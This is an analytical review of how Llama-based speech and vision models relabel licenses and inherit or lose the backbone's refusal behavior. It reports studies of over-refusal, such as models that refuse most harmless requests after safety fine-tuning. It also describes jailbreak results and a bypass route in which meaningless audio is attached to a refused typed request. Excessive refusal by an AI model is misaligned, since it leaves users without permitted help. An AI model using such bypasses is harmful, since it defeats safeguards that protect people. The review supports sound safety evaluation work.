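A speech model built on Llama 3.1 is supposed to come with Meta's agreement, a notice file, a badge and a name that begins with "Llama". But builders often publish such models under a license label like "mit" or "apache-2.0" and write little about where the models' refusal behavior came from. Most of the evidence is from Hugging Face, where each model has a page with a license field that the uploader fills in, and usually a model card. Four research teams have analyzed these pages in bulk since 2025, but none gives a separate license figure for models extended to images or sound, so their rates describe derived models in general.

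### License labels from parent to child

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected metadata on 1.86 million Hugging Face models. They linked models to their parents using the "base_model" field, where an uploader can name the model that a new one came from, and compared the license labels of each parent and child. The labels differed in 14.98% of the 320,065 pairs, or about 48,000 cases.

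Most builders keep the parent's label, but when they change it, the change usually goes in a predictable direction. For each pair of licenses, the team counted the changes both ways and kept the more common direction. For example, if 300 models went from the Gemma terms to Apache 2.0 and 20 went the other way, the direction would be Gemma to Apache. The team then looked for a single ordering of the 20 most common licenses that matched as many of these directions as possible. If the changes were random, even a good ordering would match not much more than half. The best ordering matched 132 of 140 directions and 84% of the individual changes.

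The Gemma terms come first in this ordering, followed by the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 licenses. The Llama 3 and Llama 2 licenses also come before MIT and Apache 2.0, but the Llama 3.3 license comes after MIT. DeepSeek's MIT-labeled distillation of Llama 3.3 might be one reason, because anyone who fine-tunes that model and restores Meta's label counts as moving from MIT to Llama.

Builders who drop the Gemma license label most often replace it with Apache 2.0 or MIT. Google switched to Apache only after the study, so the older Gemma terms still covered the models these builders used. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the pull toward openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

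A changed label doesn't establish a breach, though they may be right about the motive. Each model in the data has one license value, but a builder may have to convey both their own terms for the projector and Meta's for the backbone. Someone who enters "mit" and includes Meta's agreement in a file next to the weights looks the same in this data as someone who leaves the agreement out. We would have to open the repositories to tell them apart, and even then a court would have to decide whether the terms bind anyone. The 14.98% also includes harmless changes, such as a switch from MIT to Apache 2.0.

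### Ultravox and Orpheus

Ultravox is a family of speech models from Fixie.ai, a company later renamed Ultravox.ai. The *Model Card for Ultravox* for version 0.5 lists Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the backbone and MIT as the license. An earlier card lists the same license for a model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Version 0.6, which offers a choice of backbones including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and version 0.7, which uses GLM 4.6, are also labeled MIT.

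When Ultravox was new, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he would expect the model to inherit parts of the Llama 3 license despite its MIT label (Willison, 2024). The download he described was about 30 gigabytes, far too large for an encoder and a projector alone, so it almost certainly included Meta's parameters. The repository *ultravox-v0_4*, also labeled MIT, has four weight files, the first of which is 4.94 gigabytes.

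The repository for version 0.5, by contrast, contains only 696 million parameters, about 1% as many as its 70-billion-parameter backbone. That is enough for the Whisper encoder and the adapter, and the user's software has to fetch Llama separately. "MIT" therefore fairly describes what Fixie.ai distributes in this case, but users can't tell from the label alone which of the two situations applies.

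Meta's naming rule applies in both situations, and it may also cover models built on other backbones. The rule extends to models trained on Llama's outputs, and Fixie.ai's training data for Ultravox version 0.6 includes text continuations that Llama 3.1 8B generated. On a plain reading, the Gemma and Qwen versions of Ultravox would also need names beginning with "Llama".

Orpheus, from Canopy Labs, turns text into speech and doesn't take audio input, but it is a useful comparison because its backbone is Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. A re-uploaded copy of Canopy Labs' *Orpheus 3B 0.1 Finetuned* (2025), whose card is dated March 18, is labeled Apache 2.0. OpenVoiceOS's *phoonnx-orpheus*, a converted version of the model, also lists the original as Apache 2.0. But Canopy Labs' *Orpheus 3B Hi Pretrained* (2025), dated April 9 and built on the same backbone, is labeled "llama3.2". Whoever filled in the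 license field probably just made a different choice, since it is hard to think of a legal reason for the difference.

| Release | Backbone | Backbone's license | Label on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox, early version | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 | MIT |
| Ultravox 0.5 | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Llama 3.3 | MIT |
| Ultravox 0.6, Gemma version | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma terms | MIT |
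| Orpheus, March 2025 | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.2 | Apache 2.0 |
| Orpheus, April 2025 | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 |

These cards also show how missing or incorrect metadata can distort the results of a large study. The header of the early Ultravox card has no "base_model" entry, and Llama appears only in the text below it. A program that reads only that field, as Laufer and colleagues' did, would find no parent and therefore no license change. On the April Orpheus card, the model's name contains "Hi", the code for Hindi, but the language field contains "zh", the code for Chinese, so one of them must be wrong.

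Copied license labels also distort the 14.98% figure. The user iceTea911 published *orpheus lora*, a further fine-tune of Orpheus, under Apache 2.0. Hugging Face traces it back through three intermediate models to Llama 3.2. A count that compares each model with its parent records the switch from Meta's license to Apache once, near the top of the family tree, and treats each later builder who copies the Apache label as having kept the parent's license. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many models have lost the original terms at some point in their ancestry.

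### When software loads the model

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models to the programs that use them. They gathered metadata on 1.6 million models up to April 2025, selected the 9,112 with more than 20 likes, and searched GitHub for Python files containing those models' names. Because a name might appear only in a comment, they parsed each file and looked for any of 11,000 known code patterns that run a model. This left 136,375 repositories that use 6,999 models.

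Each link between a model and a repository that runs it counts as a transition. The team identified the repository's licenses with a scanning tool, then checked each pair of model and repository licenses against a compatibility table. They used an existing table for ordinary software licenses and wrote their own rules for machine learning licenses such as Meta's. One of these rules requires an application to include the model's original terms even if its own code has a different license.

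Jewitt and colleagues could classify the licenses on both sides of 362,424 links and found conflicts in 128,568 (35.5%). In 109,214 of those cases, a permissively licensed application used a model with a machine learning license. If those cases didn't count as conflicts, the rate would be 5.3%. Two older compatibility tables, one from the European Commission and one from an earlier study, gave rates of 3.2% and 1.1%. They take the gap as evidence that older tools can't handle the new licenses. This is partly true, but the gap also means that the 35.5% depends almost entirely on how Jewitt and colleagues read those licenses.

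The study's reading looks too strict for much of this software. Suppose a student writes a 200-line program that loads Llama 3.1 by name and publishes the code under the MIT license. The study would record a conflict. But the student's repository contains none of Meta's weights, so the student doesn't have to include Meta's agreement, and anyone who runs the program has to get the weights from a copy that comes under Meta's terms. If the student bundled the weights with the program, the conflict would be real. The 35.5% is best understood as the share of links in which the application has a looser license than the model, not the share that break a license.

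The study also doesn't track models built on other models, so it doesn't measure how builders of speech models handle the backbone's license terms. Its figures on training data are more relevant to such builders. Of 79,667 links between a dataset and a model trained on it, 17.5% had a license conflict, most often because a permissively licensed model was trained on data whose license requires people to share adaptations under the same terms. A builder who collects captions or recordings from public datasets could easily create the same conflict.

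### Licenses and use policies on popular models

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) measured model use with Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Counting models instead would have given an abandoned experiment the same weight as Llama. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models.

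Models with no documented license accounted for 17.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 31.2% in 2025. The share under licenses that include a use policy, such as Meta's, fell from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025. The paper's table of shares doesn't support the claim, in one of its chart captions, that licenses with use policies are replacing more open ones. The rise in undocumented licenses seems the more important trend for anyone choosing a backbone, because without a license there is no clear permission to modify the model.

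Downloads also increasingly go to intermediaries. Three organizations that mainly repackage other developers' models received over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. In the study's sample of top models, about 7% of downloads went to models that had been modified at least twice. Many people therefore get a model from someone who copied the license label from someone else. Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to trace where the most popular models came from, because the metadata often left this out.

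Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 425 (85.0%) stated a license, but only 106 (21.2%) had a use policy. The last figure excludes Alibaba's separate usage policy. Counting that policy for Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, would raise the share to about 40%.

They also searched the cards for words related to safety, but those results are harder to trust. They counted 256 cards that touch on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but the search terms for that category include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praises a model's "vision capabilities" would qualify. The terms for information security, the most common category with 288 cards, include "availability". Counts like these put an upper limit on how many developers discuss a risk, and they can't show that anyone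 tested for it.

### The hidden heritage problem

Even a card that discusses safety may not show a builder where a model's refusals came from. Chae and colleagues call this the "hidden heritage" problem. A model can pick up behavior from another model without containing any of its parameters. The other model may have written the training examples, supplied answers to imitate, or judged which of two answers was better. Chae and colleagues say developers rarely disclose these influences in a standard form, so people further down the chain can't tell whether a model's safety behavior or style of refusing came from another model. "Rarely" is their judgment, since they didn't count how many cards make such disclosures.

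A multimodal builder adds at least one more layer of training. When LLaVA refuses a request about a photograph, or fails to, the cause might be Vicuna's training or habits in the answers that GPT-4 wrote for the instruction data. A builder who credits the backbone might swap it for a newer one and expect the refusals to stay, when they came from the instruction data, or the other way around.

What the backbone's developer wrote about safety also tends to be missing from the cards of derived models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards with wording such as "automatically generated". A short card gives the next builder less information, though it doesn't mean the model is unsafe.

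Chae and colleagues propose a safety card on which developers would name the base model, list any other models that influenced the training, and report whether they compared the new model's safety with the base model's. This would be a real improvement for derived models, but the card covers multimodal safety with only a single checkbox, in a list of known gaps, for developers who didn't test it comprehensively. A builder who tested typed requests thoroughly and spoken ones not at all could tick the same box as one who tested both reasonably well.

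On the model cards for Ultravox 0.5 and 0.6, Fixie.ai states that it applied no preference tuning. It also states that it left the language model frozen, so for typed requests the model retains whatever refusal training Meta or Google gave the backbone. A reader who saw only the first statement could conclude that the model has had no safety training.

It is less clear how well refusals carry over to speech. Fixie.ai trained the adapter so that the backbone's predictions would match those it makes from text, using speech recognition recordings with continuations written by Llama 3.1 8B, along with speech translation data. The datasets on the early card include LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook readings, and Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud. Neither is likely to contain requests for help making a weapon, so the adapter was probably trained on few requests that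 the backbone would refuse. The company could test how well refusals carry over by reading a few hundred harmful requests aloud to the model. The published evaluations for version 0.6 cover translation, speech recognition, reasoning about audio and noise detection, but not refusals.

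## Designs that leave the language model unchanged

Because Fixie.ai left Ultravox's language model frozen, we know how it handles typed requests with more certainty than any test could give, but we know much less about how it handles spoken ones. Both conclusions follow from the design alone. Meta, IBM and Microsoft have used similar reasoning to make claims about their own models.

### What freezing guarantees

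Suppose a builder attaches an audio encoder and a projector to a language model and trains only those two parts. When a user types a question without attaching audio, the new parts have nothing to process. The software looks up the same word vectors as before and passes them through the same layers with the same parameters, so each possible answer has the same probability as in the original model. This holds for every text-only prompt, including those nobody tested.

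The backbone's faults carry over too. A text jailbreak that works on the backbone will work on the derived model, and if the backbone refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, the derived model will also refuse.

The unchanged model gives the same output only if the prompt is also the same. A builder who ships it with a new system prompt changes the input and may also change the model's refusals. Different numerical precision or batching can also cause tiny differences in the output, just as running the backbone alone on different hardware can.

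### LoRA with a switch

Many builders add a LoRA correction to change the language model a little. This normally ends the guarantee, even though the original parameters $W$ stay fixed, because every request now passes through $W$ plus the correction.

*AuRA* (Cheng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds speech to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by freezing the original weights and putting LoRA corrections in the first four layers. The paper describes no way of turning the corrections off for text. Instead, the method mixes 10,000 text-only questions into the training data to help preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. That may work well, but it needs to be tested.

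A builder can restore the guarantee by adding a switch, or gate, $g$:

$$h = Wx + g \cdot BAx, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the request is text only} \\ 1 & \text{if it contains an image or audio} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the vector entering a layer's weight matrix and $h$ is the vector leaving it. When $g = 0$, the second term vanishes and $h = Wx$. If $g = 0$ at every corrected matrix, the whole model computes what the backbone computed. This works only if the builder stores the correction $BA$ separately from $W$. Developers often merge $BA$ into $W$ to make the model faster, and they can then no longer remove the correction by setting $g = 0$.

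Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) proved in *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* that audio can be added to a model without changing its outputs for inputs that contain no audio, and they checked this on released models. They started from a 2-billion-parameter model that converts text, images and video into vectors for search, and attached a small gated network to each of its 28 layers to handle audio. For an input without audio, their code skips the added networks and returns the original layer's output. They chose this over multiplying the networks' output by zero because adding zero still changes the sequence of operations. In their tests, the outputs for text and images were identical before and after the change.

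Designs that leave the language model unchanged guarantee that the extended model still matches the original after any amount of further training. Some earlier designs start the new layers at zero, so the extended model matches the original at first but stops matching once training changes those layers.

Tonmoy and colleagues wanted to protect search indexes, which become useless if the vectors shift. Their model doesn't write answers, so their experiments don't test whether refusals are preserved. But the proof doesn't depend on what the model is for, so it should also apply to a chat model with the same kind of gate.

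It depends on the software setting the gate correctly. Tonmoy and colleagues also added thermal images, which they copy into the three color channels of an ordinary picture. The model can't distinguish these from normal photographs by format, so the calling program has to declare which type each image is.

### What changes once the prompt contains audio

The guarantee ends as soon as a user attaches a recording, even if every parameter of the backbone is frozen. In each attention layer, the model updates the vector at position $i$ using a weighted average over that position and the ones before it:

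$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The $v_j$ are vectors computed at the earlier positions, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. If a user sends five seconds of audio followed by a typed question, Voxtral's format puts 375 audio vectors before the first typed word. These take some of the attention weight, which changes the vectors for the typed words in the first layer and every layer after it. The answer comes last and depends on all of these vectors.

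A gated LoRA switches on its correction for the entire request, which changes how the model processes even the typed words before the audio. Partial LoRA applies the correction only at the audio positions. The typed words then pass through the original weights, but those after the audio still attend to the audio vectors.

| Design | Text-only request | Typed words before the audio | Typed words after the audio, and the answer |
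|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | same as backbone | same as backbone | change through attention |
| LoRA with a gate for the whole request | same as backbone | change | change |
| Partial LoRA | same as backbone | same as backbone | change through attention |
| LoRA without a gate | changes | change | change |

This matters for security because the user decides whether to attach a recording. If the model refuses a typed request, the user can resend it with a second of background noise, and the model will process the same words with the correction switched on. A safety test of a gated model should therefore include harmful text paired with meaningless audio, as well as harmful speech.

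### Training speech to match text

A frozen backbone may still behave differently when it receives vectors it has never seen. A projector trained on recordings and model answers learns to produce whatever vectors make those answers likely, and these could in principle steer the model away from its usual behavior. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *BLSP-KD*, where they warn that ordinary training on answers can damage a model's fit with human preferences even when the language model is frozen.

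Their alternative is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions. Here the same backbone, Qwen-7B-Chat, plays both parts. It first reads the transcript $x$ of a recording and produces a probability for every possible next token. It then receives the recording $s$ through the encoder and adapter. Training adjusts the adapter to minimize

$$-\sum_j \sum_y p(y \mid x, y_{<j}) \, \log p_\theta(y \mid s, y_{<j})$$

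where $y_{<j}$ is the answer so far, $p$ gives the predictions from text and $p_\theta$ those from speech. The loss is smallest when the two sets of predictions agree. Ordinary training rewards only the single token in the model answer, whereas this loss also takes account of the other tokens the text model considered likely.

Wang and colleagues also compare predictions while the model is still processing the request, which requires one audio vector per text token. Their adapter estimates how much of a token each slice of sound represents and adds up the estimates. When the total reaches one, it emits a vector and starts again. This let them train on recordings and transcripts alone, without spoken instructions.

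Ordinary LoRA fails in this setup because it would also change the text predictions, which are the training target. The model could then reduce the loss by making its responses to text worse until they matched its responses to speech. Partial LoRA avoids this by leaving the text computation fixed.

With the same adapter, distillation brought the answers closer to those the backbone gave to the transcripts. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap in wording, with identical answers scoring 100. Ordinary training scored 42.4 and distillation 46.1. Transcribing the speech with Whisper and sending the text to the backbone scored 50.3, so even this more direct method often changed the wording. The scores are weak evidence about refusals, since two refusals can share few words.

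A very close match would guarantee something about refusals. The usual measure of the gap between two sets of predictions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when they are identical. (The loss above equals this divergence plus a term that doesn't change while the text model is fixed.) The probability of a refusal is the total probability of all the answers that count as refusals. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, that total can't differ between text and speech by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$. For a divergence of 0.02 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms,

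$$\left| P_{\text{speech}}(\text{refuse}) - P_{\text{text}}(\text{refuse}) \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{0.02}{2}} = 0.10$$

If the backbone refuses a typed request 95% of the time, the derived model must refuse the spoken version at least 85% of the time. (A more exact calculation for this case gives about 89%.)

The divergence over the whole answer must total no more than 0.02 nats, which is a demanding condition. Divergence accumulates from token to token, so an average of 0.02 per token over a 200-token answer comes to 4 nats. The bound is then 141 percentage points, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 100. In practice, limiting divergence on the first few tokens may be enough, because refusals are so formulaic. For Qwen2.5-Omni, a divergence of 0.02 on the first token would limit the change in the probability of its usual "I'm" to 10 points.

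The larger problem is that the bound applies to individual prompts, while a builder usually knows only the average divergence over the training data. Wang and colleagues trained on about 1.9 million recordings from public speech datasets. Suppose 190 of these contained harmful requests, and the model's refusal rate on them fell from 95% for text to 5% for speech. That drop requires a divergence of at least 2.65 nats on each of the 190 prompts, but it could raise the overall average by as little as 0.0003 nats, which is too small to notice. If the training data contained no harmful requests, the average would not measure divergence on them at all.

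It is still reasonable to expect some refusals to carry over. An adapter that has learned to represent the spoken question "how do I make a cake" much as the backbone represents the typed words will probably do something similar for "how do I make a bomb", since most of the sounds and grammar are the same. But this prediction about how the adapter generalizes needs testing on spoken harmful requests, as Foo and Lee did when they measured refusals in DeSTA2.5, whose backbone is also frozen.

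### Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta added image input to Llama 3.1 by placing new cross-attention layers between the existing layers, rather than inserting image vectors into the text sequence. The new layers pass information from the image encoder's output to the text tokens. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company trained these layers and the encoder but left the language model's parameters unchanged to keep "all the text-only capabilities intact". Meta calls the result a drop-in replacement for the text model.

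The new layers do nothing without an image, and a Hugging Face repository recovers the text model from the 11-billion-parameter version by discarding them. The preservation argument therefore applies to text-only requests if Meta also left the language model unchanged after training the adapter. Meta says the language model's parameters stayed fixed during adapter training, but it doesn't say so for post-training, which included several rounds of preference tuning. Comparing the published parameters with those of Llama 3.1 would settle the question.

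To handle requests with images, Meta added safety examples during post-training and released a separate filter, Llama Guard 3 11B Vision, to screen prompts that combine text and images, rather than relying on the text model's refusals. The announcement gives no refusal rates for requests with or without images.

### Granite Speech

IBM's Granite Speech models use the gated design. In *Granite-speech*, Saon, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter and a LoRA correction on top of the 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Granite 3.3 Instruct. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the software automatically turns the correction on when a request includes audio and off when it doesn't. IBM says this keeps the model's performance on text in line with the original's.

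IBM handles speech in two calls. In the first, the model only transcribes or translates the recording. To get an answer, the developer sends the transcript back in a second call, as ordinary text with the correction off. The backbone then handles a spoken request for a bomb recipe exactly as if a user had typed the same words. This is the strongest form of inheritance for speech among these designs, and it requires no assumption about how the backbone responds to audio vectors.

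Transcription errors are the main weakness, because a misheard word can make a harmful request look harmless or the reverse. The 8-billion-parameter model got 1.5% of words wrong on clear audiobook readings but 26% on the harder of two sets of meeting recordings. Saon and colleagues also suggest saving time by caching attention computations between calls. But if the second call reused values from the first, when the correction was on, it would no longer match the original text model.

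In its safety test, IBM paired harmful text instructions from three benchmarks with audio, first quiet noise and then real recordings. When the audio was noise, the model always repeated the instruction word for word. When it was a real recording, the model repeated the instruction and then transcribed the recording. Saon and colleagues conclude that the speech interface "maintains the strong refusal behavior of the underlying text model".

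That conclusion doesn't follow, because repeating an instruction isn't refusing it. The model did nothing harmful, but its attack success rate and refusal rate in this test were apparently both zero. More likely, LoRA training on transcription and translation taught it to copy out whatever it receives. The test does show how much a little noise can change the response to typed words, but it includes no harmful speech, and the team gives no counts.

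IBM has continued the line with IBM's *Granite 4.0 1B Speech* (2026), which is again built for transcription and translation.

### Phi-4-multimodal

The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes how Microsoft added image and audio input to Phi-4-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, by training a separate LoRA adapter for each. The image adapter has 370 million parameters and the audio adapter 460 million, each roughly a tenth of the size of the language model. The language model stays frozen, and Microsoft says that its text-only performance therefore doesn't change. Unlike Granite Speech, Phi-4-Mini answers spoken questions directly with its audio adapter active.

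Microsoft also tested the safety of both models on text. It used GPT-4o to hold adversarial conversations with each model and to judge whether the responses contained violence, sexual content, self-harm or hate. In a second round, the testers put known jailbreaks in front of the prompts.

| Share of responses with harmful content | Phi-4-Mini | Phi-4-multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Average, ordinary prompts | 3.75% | 4% |
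| Average, with jailbreaks | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| Violence, with jailbreaks | 2% | 4% |
| Sexual content, with jailbreaks | 1% | 3% |

If the design works as described, the two columns should match except for chance. The most likely reason for the gap is that GPT-4o generated the conversations during each test, so the two models didn't receive identical prompts. The tests may also have used different settings. Either way, a gap of one or two points in a test like this is weak evidence that adaptation changed anything. Running a fixed list of prompts through both models without random sampling would be a better check, since any difference would then point to a software error or changed parameters.

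Microsoft added safety examples to the image and speech training data. Any refusals of image or speech requests may therefore come partly from this training, and testing the finished model can't separate its effect from the backbone's.

### What a fixed backbone costs

Leaving the backbone entirely unchanged does seem to reduce performance on the new inputs to some extent. Tonmoy and colleagues measured this by having their model match recordings to captions. With only a trained connector in front of the frozen layers, the right caption was among the top ten for 63.1% of recordings. Adding the gated networks inside the layers raised this to 66.5%, and two repetitions gave gains of 4.6 and 5.4 points. Enlarging the connector by 12 million parameters brought no improvement, while adding a similar number inside the layers gained 2.5 points.

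The loss was smaller in BLSP-KD. Adding partial LoRA raised translation scores by 0.2 and 0.5 points on two test sets and moved the answers to general questions slightly further from the text model's.

Microsoft says that cross-attention designs like Llama's do worse on image benchmarks than fully retrained models, and that its own LoRA adapters close most of the gap. Phi-4-multimodal averaged 72.0 on its image benchmarks, between the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL at 68.7 and the 7-billion-parameter version at 73.3. These scores are encouraging, but the models also differ in training data and backbone. To isolate the effect of freezing the language model, someone would have to fully retrain Phi-4-Mini on the same images.

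IBM's approach has a different drawback. Every spoken question takes two calls to the language model, and the second call includes only the words, so the model can't respond to the speaker's tone.

A gate lets the builder train extra weights inside the language model's layers for images and audio while text requests run as before. The gate itself adds very little overhead. Most of the overhead is storage for the extra weights, which are kept separate and total 830 million parameters in Phi-4-multimodal. With this design, Microsoft can rule out the damage to text refusals that retraining a backbone can cause.

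## Experiments that measure refusal before and after adaptation

LLaVA and most models built like it retrain the backbone, so nothing in their design protects its refusals. In an unusually clean experiment from October 2024, Lee and colleagues built a vision-language model on LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, Meta's 2023 chat model, and measured how refusals changed. The backbone gave harmful answers to 10.4% of harmful typed requests, and the derived model to 54.4%. Both models are now outdated.

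### Teaching LLaMA-2 to see

The training data is the most obvious possible cause of such a result, so Lee and colleagues cleaned theirs. They checked the questions and answers with a text version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the images with a second classifier that detects explicit content, then dropped every example that either one flagged. They trained the model with the two-stage LLaVA-1.5 recipe. The language model stays frozen in the first stage, so any change in how the model handles typed requests must come from the second. The team tested the model every 400 steps, and attack success on typed requests rose as training went on.

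The 54.4% is an average over two sets of requests. On SorryBench, a broad collection of unsafe requests, attack success rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts imitate the tricks people use to get around refusals, it rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. The two final rates average to 54.4% only if WildJailbreak makes up almost nine tenths of the total, so the average mostly reflects attempts to trick the model. The SorryBench rise, from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 4, is the better estimate for people who simply ask for something harmful.

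The derived model also refused fewer of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in the XSTest test set, 19.6% compared with 68.0% for LLaMA-2 Chat. When the team repeated the experiment with Vicuna 1.5 as the backbone, attack success on typed requests rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, while refusals of harmless questions hardly moved, from 27.3% to 25.3%. The Vicuna result doesn't fit the explanation that adaptation lowers safety by making a model refuse less overall. A general loss of ability doesn't explain the drop in safety either, since LLaMA-2's average over seven text benchmarks was 51.4% both before and after adaptation.

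With images, the LLaMA-2 model gave harmful answers to 96.2% of requests. This figure has no matching measurement from before adaptation, so comparing it with the backbone's 10.4% does not establish a ninefold rise. It also doesn't show whether the model would have refused more of these requests if its backbone had stayed frozen.

### Three earlier pairs

In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) compared three released vision-language models with text models from the same families: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. They asked 40 questions on forbidden topics such as fraud and privacy violations, first plainly and then preceded by each of four jailbreak texts, and labeled all 1,800 responses themselves. Every vision-language model gave harmful answers more often than its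 text counterpart. For LLaVA, the gap was 27.5 percentage points with jailbreaks and 6 without.

Human labels are a strength of this study, although the annotators agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674, where 1 is perfect agreement). The result for plain questions is weak evidence because the study used 40 of them, so a gap of 6 points is only two or three answers.

The comparison also mixes the effect of retraining with the effect of adding an image. The vision-language models always received an image, either a photograph that matched the question or a blank white one that stood in for no image. Even a blank image changes how the model processes the words, so the image may account for part of the gap. With jailbreak texts, the blank image led to more harmful answers than the matching photograph. Qwen-VL-Chat also appears to have been trained from the base version of Qwen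 rather than from Qwen-Chat. Lee and colleagues avoided both problems by training the derived model themselves and giving it text-only requests.

### Which layers changed

Lee and colleagues then looked inside the model. They gave the same harmful question to LLaMA-2 Chat and to the derived model and took the vector that each of the 32 layers produced at the last position of the prompt. For each layer, they computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors $h$ and $h'$:

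$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert h' \rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The similarity was close to 1 in the first layers and fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers. It was about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had identified as important for refusal.

This comparison doesn't show that layers 6 to 14 caused the change in refusal. Each layer works on the output of the one below, so differences accumulate with depth, and the layers above 14 had changed more. A model about to refuse and one about to answer will also have different vectors near the last layer, whatever caused the difference in behavior.

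The team's follow-up is better evidence. They repeated the training with different groups of layers frozen.

| Layers frozen during instruction tuning | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy on image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 21.3% | 65.1% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 27.4% | 65.2% |
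| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 26.1% | 48.3% |

Freezing layers improved safety only when they were the middle group. Freezing the 17 upper layers did not improve safety and made the model much worse with images, so the benefit can't just come from training fewer parameters. But with the middle group frozen, the rate was still 41.3%, four times the backbone's. Changes in the other layers are evidently enough to disrupt most of what the middle layers do for safety.

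The first row doesn't match the main results for the same model (54.4%, 96.2% and 19.6%), although it should. Its three safety scores are almost identical to those of the Vicuna version, and Lee and colleagues don't explain why. The 17-point drop from freezing the middle layers is large enough that the mismatch probably doesn't matter there, but differences of five points between rows mean little.

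### Adding safety data

Lee and colleagues tried several ways of preventing the loss by training the model to refuse. Two of them used VLGuard, a set of 2,000 images with conversations in which the assistant answers safe requests and refuses harmful ones. The team either mixed VLGuard into the instruction data or trained on VLGuard alone after the usual training.

The preference-tuning experiments used a different backbone, Tulu-2 7B, because Meta had already applied RLHF to LLaMA-2 Chat. They used DPO to train one Tulu model on text-only comparisons and another on comparisons that include images.

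| Model | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy on image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat, before adaptation | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – |
| adapted, no safety data | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| safety data mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| safety data afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| merged (explained below) | 0.3% | 0.7% | not reported | 61.6% |
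| Tulu-2, adapted, no safety data | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3% |
| DPO on text comparisons | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.4% |
| DPO on image comparisons | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3% |

Mixing in safety data from VLGuard nearly eliminated harmful answers to requests with images, with almost no downside, but it did little to reduce harmful answers to text-only requests. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between learning to process images and learning to refuse. A simpler explanation may be that VLGuard's requests all come with images, so the model had little practice refusing text-only ones.

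Despite the 3.1% for images, attacks on the model succeeded 39.5% of the time on SIUO, a test set where the harm comes from combining an innocent picture with an innocent request. The rate was 0.4% on MM-SafetyBench and zero on FigStep, which put harmful words or pictures in the image.

Training on safety data afterwards fixed the model's responses to both kinds of request, but also made it refuse almost three quarters of the harmless ones. Accuracy fell to 42.3%, almost entirely because of one benchmark, MME, where the score dropped from 61.2% to 2.0%. On the other two benchmarks, the model lost 3 and 5 points. MME's questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and damaged vision alone can't explain a score of 2.0%. The model probably refused to answer, or answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

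Some of this over-refusal was avoidable. In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) also trained an already trained LLaVA-1.5 further on VLGuard. With VLGuard alone, the model answered only 52.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest. When they added 5,000 ordinary examples, it answered 77.2%. Attack success on two sets of image requests stayed below 0.2% with both training sets.

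Newer models also become too cautious after training on VLGuard. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2-VL-7B then refused nearly half of a set of harmless requests even when the accompanying image was blank. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a rise in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on harmless requests from 21.0% to 95.0%.

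In the Tulu experiments, text comparisons barely improved safety on images, as one might expect. Surprisingly, image comparisons reduced attack success on typed requests more than text comparisons did. It's hard to say why, because the two datasets differ in more than the images. Lee and colleagues also give no scores for Tulu-2 before adaptation, so it's unclear how much of the original safety either dataset restored.

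The remedy they recommend is weight merging, which means averaging the parameters of two models:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.4 \cdot \theta_{\text{safe}} + 0.6 \cdot \theta_{\text{chat}}$$

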